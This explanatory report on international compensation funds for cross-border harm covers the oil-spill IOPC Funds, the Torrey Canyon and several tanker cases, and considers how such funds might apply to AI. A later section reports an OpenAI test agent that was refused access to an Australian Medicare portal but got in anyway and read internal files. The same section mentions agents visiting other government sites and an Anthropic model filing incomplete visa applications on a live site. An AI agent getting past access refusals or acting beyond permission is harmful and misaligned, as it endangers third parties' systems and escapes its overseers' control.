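# International compensation funds for cross-border harm from advanced technologies: precedents and the design of a fund for AI

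## Why harm that crosses a border often goes uncompensated

An international compensation fund is a standing body that collects money from an industry, from states or from both, and pays people for harm that reached them from another country. States have built schemes of roughly this kind for oil spills and nuclear accidents, among other things, but nobody appears to have set one up for artificial intelligence. Harm is transboundary when an activity carried out in, or controlled from, one state causes damage to people in another. Victims often get nothing, mostly because the defendant and any money for compensation are abroad.

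The modern schemes grew out of the loss of the supertanker *Torrey Canyon*. On 18 March 1967 the ship ran onto rocks between Land's End and the Scilly Isles with about 120,000 tons of crude oil aboard. The Australian judge Rares (2017) writes in *Ships that Changed the Law* that the spill damaged 120 miles of Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy. It was unclear whom the injured could sue. The Barracuda Tanker Corporation owned the ship, the Union Oil Company of California had it on a 20-year charter, and British Petroleum had hired it for that voyage. It flew the Liberian flag under an Italian captain. Sources disagree even on the owner's nationality. Rares calls Barracuda Bermudian, while Time's *Insurance in the Wake of the Torrey Canyon* describes it as incorporated in Liberia and controlled from Wall Street.

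### What a foreign victim has to get through

A victim needs a court with jurisdiction (legal power) over the defendant. The British government issued writs in England and Bermuda and invited Barracuda to accept the English courts, but by late June the company had not agreed, according to Hansard (1967). Maritime law offered another route to jurisdiction, because a claimant can sometimes arrest another ship of the same owner. Barracuda had two, and nobody expected either to come near Britain. In July one of them, the *Lake Palourde*, entered Singapore harbour after a supply boat failed to meet it outside the three-mile limit. Within minutes a British government lawyer and a court bailiff were aboard with a warrant. French lawyers chased the ship by launch as it left but had to give up at the limit. They caught it a year later in Rotterdam.

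The two governments got their defendant into court with the help of lawyers waiting in Singapore. A private claimant such as a Cornish hotelier had no such help. The Attorney General, Sir Elwyn Jones, told the Commons that private claimants would have had to sue "almost certainly in foreign courts" (Hansard, 1969). Individuals with a complaint about AI can face the same difficulty, as did an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI for defamation (Tran, 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*).

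Once a court takes the case, it has to decide whose law applies, and the choice can greatly change the value of the claim. Courts often apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, but the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on the high seas. In England, the owner could limit its liability to about £1.75 million, based on the ship's tonnage. In New York, Barracuda and Union Oil asked to limit theirs to $50, the value they put on their remaining interest in the sunken ship and its freight (*In the Matter of the Complaint of Barracuda Tanker Corporation*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 1969). In Tran's hypothetical AI case, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The local firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the law on the American developer's liability is unsettled.

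Claimants must also prove fault under ordinary negligence law, which the English town of Southport failed to do in the 1950s. A small tanker, the *Inverpool*, stranded in an estuary after its steering failed, and the master discharged 400 tons of oil to save the vessel and crew. The oil covered the town's foreshore, and Southport sued, eventually losing in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The master had acted out of necessity, and the town had accused him only of negligent navigation, which it could not prove. It had not alleged that poor upkeep caused the steering to fail.

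Fault looked easier to prove in the case of the *Torrey Canyon*, whose captain had left the ship on autopilot. It was less clear whether the crew legally worked for Barracuda or Union Oil, so a court might have found the crew careless without knowing which company was liable.

Barracuda could also dispute causation, the link between its conduct and the loss. British aircraft had bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. When a colonel who leased an island claimed for damage to its plants and animals, Barracuda's lawyers replied that the bombing had released most of the oil. According to Rares's chronology, almost the whole cargo had leaked by the day before the first raid. The defence may therefore have been weak, but the colonel would still have had to pay for the evidence to defeat it.

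A defendant can also be judgment-proof, meaning its assets and insurance are too small to cover an award. After the Torrey Canyon was wrecked, its owner, Barracuda, had two tankers left. The ship carried $16.5 million of hull insurance, but hull insurance pays the owner for the ship, not the people harmed by the spill. The British, French and Guernsey governments therefore pursued Union Oil too. They described it as "author and architect of the schemes and entities, including Barracuda", and in March 1969 a US appeals court let them bring claims unrelated to the navigation of the ship. Few private victims could afford to litigate such claims long enough to win.

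The last obstacle is enforcement. A judgment is worth money only where the defendant has assets and the courts will recognise it. Britain avoided this problem because Barracuda's insurer had posted a £3 million bond to free the *Lake Palourde*. Claimants without such security must take their judgment to courts abroad, which may refuse to enforce it. In 2009 a federal court in Florida declined to enforce about $97 million that a Nicaraguan court had awarded to banana workers against the American companies Dole and Dow over a pesticide. It objected, among other things, that Nicaragua's statute presumed causation and gave the companies no real chance to rebut that presumption. A country that makes proof easier for its own citizens may thus win them judgments that cannot be enforced where the defendant has assets.

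In November 1969 the owners and charterers of the *Torrey Canyon* settled with Britain and France for £3 million, the amount of the bond. The governments put the damage at about £6 million. Britain received half the settlement, £1.5 million, but a minister later told the House of Lords that the public sector had spent about £3.4 million (Hansard, 1978). The owners also set aside up to £25,000 in total for private claimants in both countries, as a favour and without admitting any duty. When a member asked in 1967 what was being done for people in the seaside resorts, Jones answered that it was "a little premature to speak of compensation until we have won the action" (Hansard, 1967). Jones later called the settlement fair. He was probably right, given that he expected a trial in Singapore and an appeal to take perhaps four to seven years.

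### When the victim looks to a state instead

A government has more money than a shell company, but its responsibility under international law is separate from the company's civil liability. State responsibility arises when a state breaks an international obligation of its own, for example by licensing a dangerous plant near a border without assessing the risk to its neighbour. The injured state normally brings the claim, and its citizens depend on its willingness to act. Civil liability is the duty of a company or person to pay damages, usually under national law, whether or not any government did wrong. If a tanker runs aground because its captain was careless, and the state whose flag it flies has breached no obligation, victims can bring only a civil claim.

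According to the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, outer space is essentially the only area where states have accepted liability to pay compensation without having broken a rule (*Draft principles on the allocation of loss*, 2006). For AI, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that human rights law already obliges states to regulate against the risk of human extinction. Even if they are right, a duty to regulate would not by itself give an injured person a company to collect compensation from.

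The Commission wrote its principles for lawful activities that no special treaty covers. The *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006, text available from the Centre for International Law) say that each state should make sure "prompt and adequate compensation" is available to foreign victims of hazardous activities on its territory or under its control. The state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, it should also require a national industry-wide fund, and if these measures fall short, it should see that more money is available. Foreign victims should have remedies no less prompt, adequate and effective than those available to local victims of the same incident. States should also try to conclude treaties for particular hazards, with industry or state funds to supplement what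 the operator can pay.

The Commission wrote the principles as a non-binding declaration, partly because it thought that states would accept this more readily than a treaty that forced them to harmonise their laws. Sixteen years later, states had still not decided what to do with the text. In the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), the Assembly's legal committee commended the principles to governments "once again", asked for further comments and proposed to return to the subject at the session that opens in 2027.

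The principles also fit AI imperfectly, because the Commission's commentary limits them to activities that risk significant harm "through their physical consequences". They might cover harm from an AI system that wrecks a power station, but almost certainly not harm from a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a foreign politician.

### The devices that treaties use

Diplomats in Brussels were already working on the oil problem the day Jones announced his settlement. The convention they adopted in 1969 and the fund that followed in 1971 combined several legal devices that recur in nearly every later scheme.

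Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not anyone was careless. The claimant still has to prove the loss and its cause. The national maritime law associations that opposed it for tankers argued that it was foreign to the law of the sea and that oil, unlike nuclear power, posed no exceptional danger. Strict liability was adopted for tankers anyway, so claimants in Southport's position no longer had to prove carelessness.

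Channelling directs all claims to one party, such as the shipowner or the reactor operator, and usually bars claims against others. Victims of a shipping accident, for example, do not have to establish who employed the captain. However, channelling may prevent victims from claiming against a richer company that was also involved.

A liability cap is the most that the liable party must pay for one incident. Insurers find a known maximum easier to cover, but victims are not fully compensated when the damage exceeds it. Rares, citing the maritime lawyers Nicholas Gaskell and Craig Forrest, describes the dismal pattern that results, in which a disaster shows the limit is too low, states raise it, and the next disaster shows the new one is too low as well.

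Compulsory insurance requires whoever runs a risky activity to insure against the harm it may cause. Under the 1969 oil pollution convention, member states must not let their tankers trade without a certificate of insurance. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, so it matters much less if the owner cannot pay.

Tiers are layers of money, each paying only when the layer below it is exhausted or cannot be reached. *HNS treaty to enter into force in 2027* (2026), from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, describes a simple case for chemicals and other hazardous cargoes. The shipowner pays up to its limit, and a fund then adds more, up to a combined 250 million SDR per incident.

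A levy is a compulsory contribution to a fund, based on a measured quantity. The IOPC Funds (2025), the intergovernmental bodies that compensate for tanker spills, needed £8 million for their General Fund and divided it by the 1,445,223,684 tonnes of oil received in member states in 2024. This gave a levy of £0.0055355 a tonne, so a company that had received ten million tonnes would owe about £55,000.

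Recourse is a fund's right to recover its payments from whoever caused the harm. It lets the fund pay victims first and settle who was at fault afterwards. Without it, careful contributors would pay for harm caused by careless ones who could have paid for it themselves.

Treaties state their limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. The SDR's value is based on a basket of five currencies: the dollar, euro, yuan, yen and pound (IMF 2026). One SDR was worth about $1.34 on 3 December 2026, according to the IMF's *Currency units per SDR for December 2026* (2026), so the chemicals ceiling was roughly $334 million. The *Torrey Canyon* bond shows why drafters avoid a single currency. Its £3 million was worth $8.4 million in July 1967, but Britain devalued the pound that November, and the American press report in the Congressional Record's *Oil Pollution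 Settlement* (1969) gives the same sum as $7.2 million. A basket reduces the effect of one currency's devaluation but doesn't protect against inflation.

### Funds, pools and commissions

A compensation fund is set up before an accident and pays victims directly, under its own rules, from levies or state contributions. An insurance pool is a group of insurers that jointly cover a risk too big for any one of them, such as an accident at a nuclear plant. The pool pays only when a policyholder is liable, so a victim with no liable policyholder gets nothing from it. States create a claims commission after the event to decide many claims, often against a single state, and close it when the work is done. These categories can overlap, as with the commission that handled claims from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, which had a fund attached.

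Several of the schemes that later sections draw on have never paid anyone, while the IOPC Funds have been involved in more than 150 oil incidents in over 45 years, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In just one of those incidents, the *Princess Empress* spill in the Philippines, the fund and the shipowner's insurer had paid 34,063 claims, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025).

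| Scheme | Year adopted or set up | Who pays | Has it paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil from tankers | 1971; remade in 1992 | Shipowner and insurer, then companies that receive oil | Yes, for over four decades |
| Chemicals at sea | 1996; revised in 2010 | Shipowner and insurer, then companies that receive the cargo | No; in force from 29 November 2027 |
| Nuclear (Convention on Supplementary Compensation) | 1997; in force 2015 | Operator or its state, then all member states | No |
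| Space objects | 1972 | The launching state | One settlement: the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million in 1981 |
| Biotechnology | 2010; in force 2018 | The operator, under national law; no fund | No known payment |
| COVAX vaccines | 2021 | Donors, through a charge on each dose | Unclear; it opened to claims in 2021 |
| Kuwait war claims | 1991 | Iraq, from its oil revenue | Yes, about $52 billion, completed in 2022 |
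| Climate loss and damage | 2022 | States, by voluntary contribution | First grants were due in 2026 |

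## How a working fund runs: oil spills from tankers

The regime for tanker spills is the closest to a complete model of an international compensation fund. The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds have paid out £823 million since October 1978 and still had 15 incidents open at the end of 2025. The shipowner and its insurer pay first, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. The 1992 Fund, named after the year of its treaty, then pays further compensation, up to a combined total of 203 million special drawing rights (SDR), about $272 million, per incident. In countries that have opted for extra cover, the Supplementary Fund raises the maximum to SDR 750 million, about $1 billion. Companies that receive oil by sea finance both Funds.

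The 1992 Fund has 123 member states, of which Iraq is the newest. The Supplementary Fund has 34, including the Solomon Islands, whose membership began on 27 November 2026.

### The shipowner's share

Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which updated the 1969 oil pollution treaty, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for pollution damage from a spill, except in a few cases such as an act of war, an exceptional natural disaster or sabotage by an outsider. In exchange, the owner can cap what it owes unless it caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly while knowing that damage would probably follow. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance up to the cap.

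The cap rises with the ship's gross tonnage, which measures its internal volume rather than the weight of its cargo. The current scale took effect in November 2003.

| Gross tonnage | Most the owner must pay for one incident |
|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | SDR 4.51 million |
| 5,000 to 140,000 | SDR 4.51 million, plus SDR 631 for each ton above 5,000 |
| Over 140,000 | SDR 89.77 million |

The *Bow Jubail* struck a jetty in Rotterdam in 2018 and spilled about 217 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its gross tonnage of 23,196 is 18,196 above the 5,000 threshold. Multiplying that excess by SDR 631 gives SDR 11.48 million, and adding the basic SDR 4.51 million gives a cap of SDR 15.99 million, or about $21 million.

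### When the two Funds pay

The 1992 Fund pays when the damage exceeds the cap, when the owner and insurer cannot pay, or when the owner has a valid defence. If a saboteur causes the spill, for example, the owner owes nothing but victims can still claim from the Fund. Neither the owner nor the Fund pays for a spill caused by an act of war.

The 1992 Fund's ceiling of SDR 203 million includes whatever the owner pays, as the IOPC Funds' *2024 Financial Statements and Auditor's Report and Opinion* explain. Suppose a tanker of 100,000 gross tons causes SDR 900 million of damage on the coast of Japan. The owner pays up to its cap of SDR 64.5 million. The 1992 Fund adds SDR 138.5 million to reach its ceiling, and the Supplementary Fund, which Japan has joined, adds another SDR 547 million. That leaves SDR 150 million unpaid, and each claimant receives the same fraction of their loss. India belongs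 only to the 1992 Fund, so the same spill on its coast would leave SDR 697 million unpaid.

Oil companies would bear only part of the Supplementary Fund's share. Under TOPIA, a voluntary agreement of 2006, tanker owners and their insurers promise to refund half of what the Supplementary Fund pays, according to the IOPC Funds' *2024 Financial Statements and Auditor's Opinion* (2025). In the Japanese example they would return SDR 273.5 million. They have not had to refund anything so far, because no incident has been large enough to reach the Supplementary Fund since states created it in 2003, after the *Erika* and *Prestige* spills exceeded the compensation limits then in force.

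### How the levy works

A company must contribute if it received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state during the calendar year. Governments report how much each company received, but they do not owe the money. The Funds invoice the companies directly. In 2025 the IOPC Funds sent invoices for over £62 million to only 261 contributors.

A company that receives 149,000 tonnes pays nothing, while one that receives 151,000 pays on all of it. Companies under common control must add their receipts together, so an importer cannot get below the threshold by splitting its business among subsidiaries.

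The General Fund covers the cost of running the organisation and the first SDR 4 million of each incident. If an incident costs more, the Funds open a separate account for it, called a Major Claims Fund, and raise a levy for that incident alone.

In November 2025 the Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, approved four levies totalling £34.5 million, payable by 1 March 2026. The IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025) lists the amounts. The last column of the table applies all four levies to the earlier example of a company that receives ten million tonnes of oil a year. For simplicity, it assumes that the company's receipts were the same in each relevant year and that all contributors together received 1.445 billion tonnes each year, the 2024 total used to calculate the General Fund rate.

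| Account | Levy | Owed by a company receiving 10 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| General Fund | £8 million | £55,355 |
| *Marine Honour* (Singapore, 2024) | £15 million | £103,790 |
| *Bow Jubail* (Netherlands, 2018) | £6.5 million | £44,976 |
| *Princess Empress* (Philippines, 2023) | £5 million | £34,597 |
| Total | £34.5 million | £238,718 |

The total is about 2.4 pence a tonne, for oil that sells for hundreds of pounds a tonne. Contributors could afford even a much larger disaster. If the 1992 Fund had to raise SDR 200 million for one spill, the company in the table would owe roughly £1.4 million.

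The relevant years differ because each Major Claims Fund levy depends on the oil a company received in the year before the incident. A refiner's share of the *Bow Jubail* bill is therefore based on the oil it received in 2017, even if it has since stopped importing. Contributors cannot avoid a bill by leaving after an accident, and new members such as Iraq do not pay for earlier spills.

The Fund raises most of its money only after an incident, so contributors keep it until it is needed. The timing worked well enough after the *Marine Honour* spilled oil in June 2024. The Assembly approved a first levy of £30 million that November, and contributors had to pay by March 2025. The Fund paid out almost £18 million in compensation over the rest of 2025.

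Until contributions arrive, the Funds rely on a reserve. In 2024, unforeseen spending on the *Gulfstream* and *Marine Honour* spills reduced the General Fund to £13.5 million, below the £15 million the Assembly wanted it to hold. The Assembly set the reserve at £19 million for 2026. That is still small compared with the SDR 203 million ceiling, so the Funds depend on contributors paying promptly when a large bill arrives.

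By November 2025, contributors had paid 99.58% of everything the 1992 Fund had ever levied. That percentage leaves out any company that was never invoiced because its government did not report its oil. At the end of 2025, 30 members had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic's missing reports went back to 1999. Since November 2023 the Director, who heads the Funds' staff, has been able to send invoices based on estimates. The Fund also withholds payment on a government's own claims if its reports are two years overdue or any of its contributors is two years behind on payments, but it still pays private victims.

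The organisation has a staff of 26. In 2025 the 1992 Fund spent £5.5 million on administration and £2.6 million on experts, lawyers and other costs of handling claims, and paid £34.2 million in compensation. That is about 23 pence of overhead for each pound of compensation. The ratio would be lower in years with larger disasters.

### Which countries carry the cost

Contributions depend on how much oil is received, so most of the money comes from a few countries with large refineries and ports. The ten largest shares for 2024, according to the IOPC Funds, are listed below. The country figures add up to 1.425 billion tonnes, slightly less than the total used for the General Fund rate.

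| Country | Oil received, million tonnes | Share of the 1992 Fund | Share of the Supplementary Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 246.2 | 17.3% | Not a member |
| Japan | 141.7 | 9.9% | 16.0% |
| South Korea | 140.1 | 9.8% | 15.8% |
| Italy | 99.0 | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Netherlands | 89.8 | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| Singapore | 80.8 | 5.7% | Not a member |
| Spain | 73.7 | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Thailand | 54.6 | 3.8% | Not a member |
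| France | 48.2 | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| United Kingdom | 45.6 | 3.2% | 5.1% |

The United States and China are two of the world's largest oil importers, but the United States is only an observer at the 1992 Fund, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong. India, the largest contributor, proposed revising the Fund's treaty in a paper submitted for the November 2025 meeting. It withdrew the paper on the opening day and asked to discuss it at a later session.

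In 2024, 38 member states received no contributing oil and so added nothing to the General Fund levy. Many are small coastal or island countries. For them this is a good bargain and arguably a fair one, since tankers pass their coasts carrying oil to other countries.

Russia is also among the 38, and its case is harder to defend. It exports large amounts of oil, but the levy falls on whoever receives the cargo. Sellers may bear part of the cost through a lower price, but they are not billed. Russian victims have the same cover as any others. In December 2024 two Russian river tankers, the *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239*, broke up in a storm in the Kerch Strait. By November 2025 Russian crews had collected over 183,000 tonnes of contaminated sand and soil, and the Russian delegation said its government was still considering whether to apply to the Fund. If it does, the government's own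 claims will have to wait, because Russian contributors have unpaid bills from earlier years.

The Supplementary Fund treats every member state as receiving at least a million tonnes of oil. If a state receives less, the state itself pays the contribution on the shortfall. Slovakia and Slovenia, which received none in 2024, each account for 0.11% of the total. If the Supplementary Fund ever had to raise SDR 100 million, each would owe around SDR 112,000.

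### *Gulfstream*: nobody to sue

On the night of 5 February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and released an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. The oil also reached Bonaire, a Dutch island about 800 kilometres to the west. The barge had no insurer and no known flag, and investigators have still not established who owned it.

The Tanzanian ship registry listed a person living in Panama as the owner. Panama told the Fund's Executive Committee that its tax authority had recorded the person as a foreigner, and that the barge's tug, the *Solo Creed*, was not on Panama's ship register. Angola arrested the tug in May 2024 for entering oil field exclusion zones. It escaped that November and had not been recaptured by the end of 2025.

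Without the Fund, victims in Tobago would have been worse off than the governments that pursued the *Torrey Canyon*'s owner, because that owner was known and had another ship. Claimants went to an office the Fund opened in Trinidad in June 2024. By the end of 2025 the office had received 357 claims for $48.5 million, from the fishing industry and from those who cleaned up in Tobago and Bonaire. It had assessed 236, and the Fund had paid the equivalent of £4.9 million. That is a small part of the sum claimed, but the gap does not show how much the Fund still owes, because claims can be inflated or fail the Fund's rules.

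The owner of a barge that size would normally have been liable for up to SDR 4.51 million. With no owner to pay, the Fund must cover that share too, and it has nobody to recover the money from. In November 2024 the Assembly therefore called for £10 million from oil receivers. Trinidad and Tobago is one of the 38 members that received no contributing oil in 2024, so the companies paying to clean its beaches are mostly in countries such as India and Japan.

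*Gulfstream* is probably the most useful of these incidents for designing an AI fund, because an AI agent could also do damage abroad without anyone being able to identify its operator. The Fund could pay without knowing the owner because the oil was obviously coming from a wrecked barge off the coast. With AI, showing that a system caused the harm may be as hard as finding out who ran it.

### *Terranova*: a small ship and a large bill

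The *Terranova* capsized and sank in Manila Bay on 25 July 2024. It measured 498 gross tons, so the treaty capped its owner's liability at SDR 4.51 million, about $6 million. An insurer that spends more than the cap can claim the excess from the Fund. The ship's insurer, Steamship Mutual, has claimed $12.6 million for clean-up and oil removal and another $7.9 million for work on the wreck. The clean-up and oil-removal claims alone are about twice the cap, and they do not include payments to fishers.

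The smaller the ship, the sooner its owner reaches the liability cap and the more the oil receivers pay. Owners responded to this problem in 2006 with the Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement, or STOPIA. It covers tankers of up to 29,548 gross tons whose insurers belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs, an association of mutual insurers that pool large shipping claims. Under the agreement, the owner's side refunds the 1992 Fund until the owner's side has paid SDR 20 million in total. The tonnage limit is the size at which the treaty's own liability cap reaches SDR 20 million.

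STOPIA does not change what victims can claim. They still deal with the insurer and the Fund, and the Fund gets its refund afterwards. In the *Bow Jubail* spill, for example, the voluntary cap of SDR 20 million was about SDR 4 million higher than the treaty cap of SDR 15.99 million, and in 2024 the insurer refunded the Fund £4 million.

For the *Terranova*, STOPIA raises the owner's share from about $6 million to $27 million, which will probably not be enough. By the end of 2025, 41,516 people and businesses from Bataan, Cavite and Bulacan had filed claims, many of them at mobile offices that toured the affected towns. If the Fund accepted the insurer's claims in full, only about $6 million would be left under STOPIA's voluntary limit, or roughly $150 for each claimant. The Fund expects to have to pay some of the compensation itself.

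Payments have been slow. Within four months of the sinking, the Director had permission to pay claims and had signed an interim payment agreement, the IOPC Funds announced in November 2024. But fisheries experts first had to estimate what people in each area normally caught and how the spill had changed prices. The first assessments for Bataan went out towards the end of 2025, and payments were due to start in early 2026, about a year and a half after the accident.

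### *Marine Honour*: one collision, two countries

On 14 June 2024 the dredger *Vox Maxima* hit the tanker *Marine Honour* at Singapore's Pasir Panjang terminal. About 400 cubic metres of heavy fuel oil escaped and spread along the coasts of Singapore and Malaysia. Both countries belong to the 1992 Fund, so the border made little difference to who could claim.

By the end of 2025 the claims office in Singapore had registered 592 claims for about S$73 million and had approved 268. The claimants included 137 fishers from Johor, in Malaysia, who asked for a total of 609,762 ringgit, or around $1,100 each, for damaged property and lost income. These sums were too small to justify suing a foreign shipowner, but the fishers could claim from the Fund without doing so. Officials from the Funds met the local fishermen's association in Malaysia in August 2025, and the Fund hired fisheries experts from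 a Malaysian university to assess the claims. But the experts did not visit the fishing communities until December, 18 months after the collision, and had not finished their assessment by the end of the year.

The owner's liability was again capped at SDR 4.51 million, since the *Marine Honour* measured 4,709 gross tons, but this time there was no voluntary top-up. The ship's insurer, QBE, is outside the International Group, and the IOPC Funds do not list the spill among those that STOPIA covers. If the agreement had applied, the owner's side would have paid up to SDR 15.5 million more, or about £16 million. That is slightly more than the £15 million levy that contributors were asked to pay for the spill by March 2026. A voluntary agreement can shift a lot of money between industries, but only for owners with a qualifying insurer.

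The Fund is using its right of recourse to claim against money that the dredger's owner and insurer have set aside under a separate treaty limiting liability for maritime claims in general.

### A spill the Funds will not pay for

The tanker *Caroline Bezengi* exposed a large gap in the cover in 2026. The ship was carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude when a suspected limpet mine disabled it off Yemen on 8 June. It drifted for three weeks and ran aground on a wildlife sanctuary off Oman. According to The Maritime Executive's *Spill From Grounded Tanker Begins to Reach Oman's Shores*, the owner did not answer requests for help, and the insurer was an unknown firm claiming offices in Kyrgyzstan.

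On those facts the case looks like a larger *Gulfstream*, and Oman is a member of the 1992 Fund. But the Funds told Reuters that they had no role because the incident was an "act of war". They may be right, but the treaty requires the Fund to prove it, and nobody has claimed responsibility for the blast. Omani victims can claim up to SDR 203 million if the attack counts as ordinary sabotage, but nothing from the Fund if it counts as war. A claimant might also argue that much of the damage came from three weeks of neglect rather than from the mine.

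*Nobody's Oil*, by the blogger karat, reports that Greenpeace has identified more than 609 possible slicks in the Gulf and the Arabian Sea since war broke out in the region in February 2026. It argues that the exclusion applies to any of them that can be traced to an attack. The question is still open, however, because the Funds gave only their own view of one incident, and under the 1992 treaty a victim who disagrees can sue the Fund in the courts of the country where the damage occurred.

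## Checking whether a fund is needed: what victims of AI abroad can claim now

Unlike the victim of an oil spill, someone harmed by an AI system run from another country has no compensation fund to apply to, and must rely on lawsuits, insurance and whatever their government can negotiate. A new fund is worth building only if these fail, and the evidence on that from the best-documented incident so far is mixed.

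### An American agent in an Australian portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased agent, an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as visiting websites, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent was refused access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but got in anyway. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

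| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while going back over old test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
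| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in California. Australia learned of it 83 days after it happened and 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it.

The agent read aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Albanese agreed that personal details seemed safe, but outsiders cannot check because the government has not published its review's findings. The first account was also incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that ministers described the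 agents' visits to three other government sites as normal use of public information. By early October the count had reached at least five Australian sites, and The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) reported that agents had also reached non-public data on a New South Wales government site.

Only OpenAI has stated a cost. It was spending more than US$500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, on reviewing its agents' attacks, but that covers many incidents besides this one. Australia has paid for overnight work by security analysts, a forensic investigation, a task force and a review by several agencies, and the responsible minister has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. The government has not published the cost of any of this. OpenAI has apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent future attacks,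 but it has announced no payment, and Australia has announced no claim. Taxpayers are therefore bearing the government's costs, which are probably small for a government.

Nobody has been prosecuted either. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prosecution would not have been easy even if someone had. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), pointed out that an offence such as unauthorised access to restricted data requires intention or knowledge. An AI agent cannot legally have either, so a prosecutor would have to prove that people at the company did.

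### What Australia plans to change

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time and a possible offence for a company that develops a harmful model and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Albanese also promised a regulator that can impose large penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Several of the recommendations only ask officials to consider an idea.

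None of the measures announced so far would give a victim a new right to damages. A fine goes to the state, which was the victim this time, but a hospital or a shopkeeper would get nothing. The reporting duty might help victims more, because nobody can claim for harm they don't know about, and Services Australia seems not to have noticed the intrusion until OpenAI told it. However, the review suggests protecting companies that come forward, along the lines of Australia's "limited use" rule, which restricts how the government may use what a company volunteers about a cyber attack. If the drafters follow that model closely, a victim might learn of the harm and still be unable to use the report in court.

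### Other victims in a second country

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' behaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). It is unclear how many are outside the United States or whether any lost money. The better-known incidents of 2026 mostly had American victims. For example, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete applications on the State Department's live visa site (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them.

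People abroad, including the Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, have complained about false statements by chatbots. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a child murderer. It asked the data protection authority to order a correction and impose a fine, but again neither would have paid the man anything.

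No AI developer is publicly known to have compensated a victim in another country for an autonomous system's actions. This is weak evidence that existing remedies are inadequate, because the known harms have been small and gave victims little reason to sue.

### European victims from 9 December 2026

Europe has gone furthest in adapting its law. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether or not it comes with a device. The manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect causes harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court can take into account that the product kept learning after its sale.

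Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they did not use for work. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, although European data protection law separately provides compensation for some privacy harms. The directive removes the liability cap that member states could impose under the 1985 version.

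The rules on proof are the biggest change for victims of AI. A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but has four kinds of help:

- Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
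- If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes causation.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. In an AI case the claimant does not have to explain how the system works inside.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI models, which often behave in ways their developers did not expect.

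If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets a victim sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, and in some cases the warehouse company or the distributor. This works well for an imported robot, but it may not work for a chatbot that a foreign company offers directly over the internet, because there may be no importer or distributor. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

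If the Medicare portal had been French, the directive would not have helped, because the claimant would have been a government agency, nobody was injured, and the data was for professional use. The model was also still in testing, so OpenAI had probably not placed it on any market.

The legislators evidently expected some victims to go unpaid. The directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, for people who cannot get compensation because no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent. This provision applies only to national schemes.

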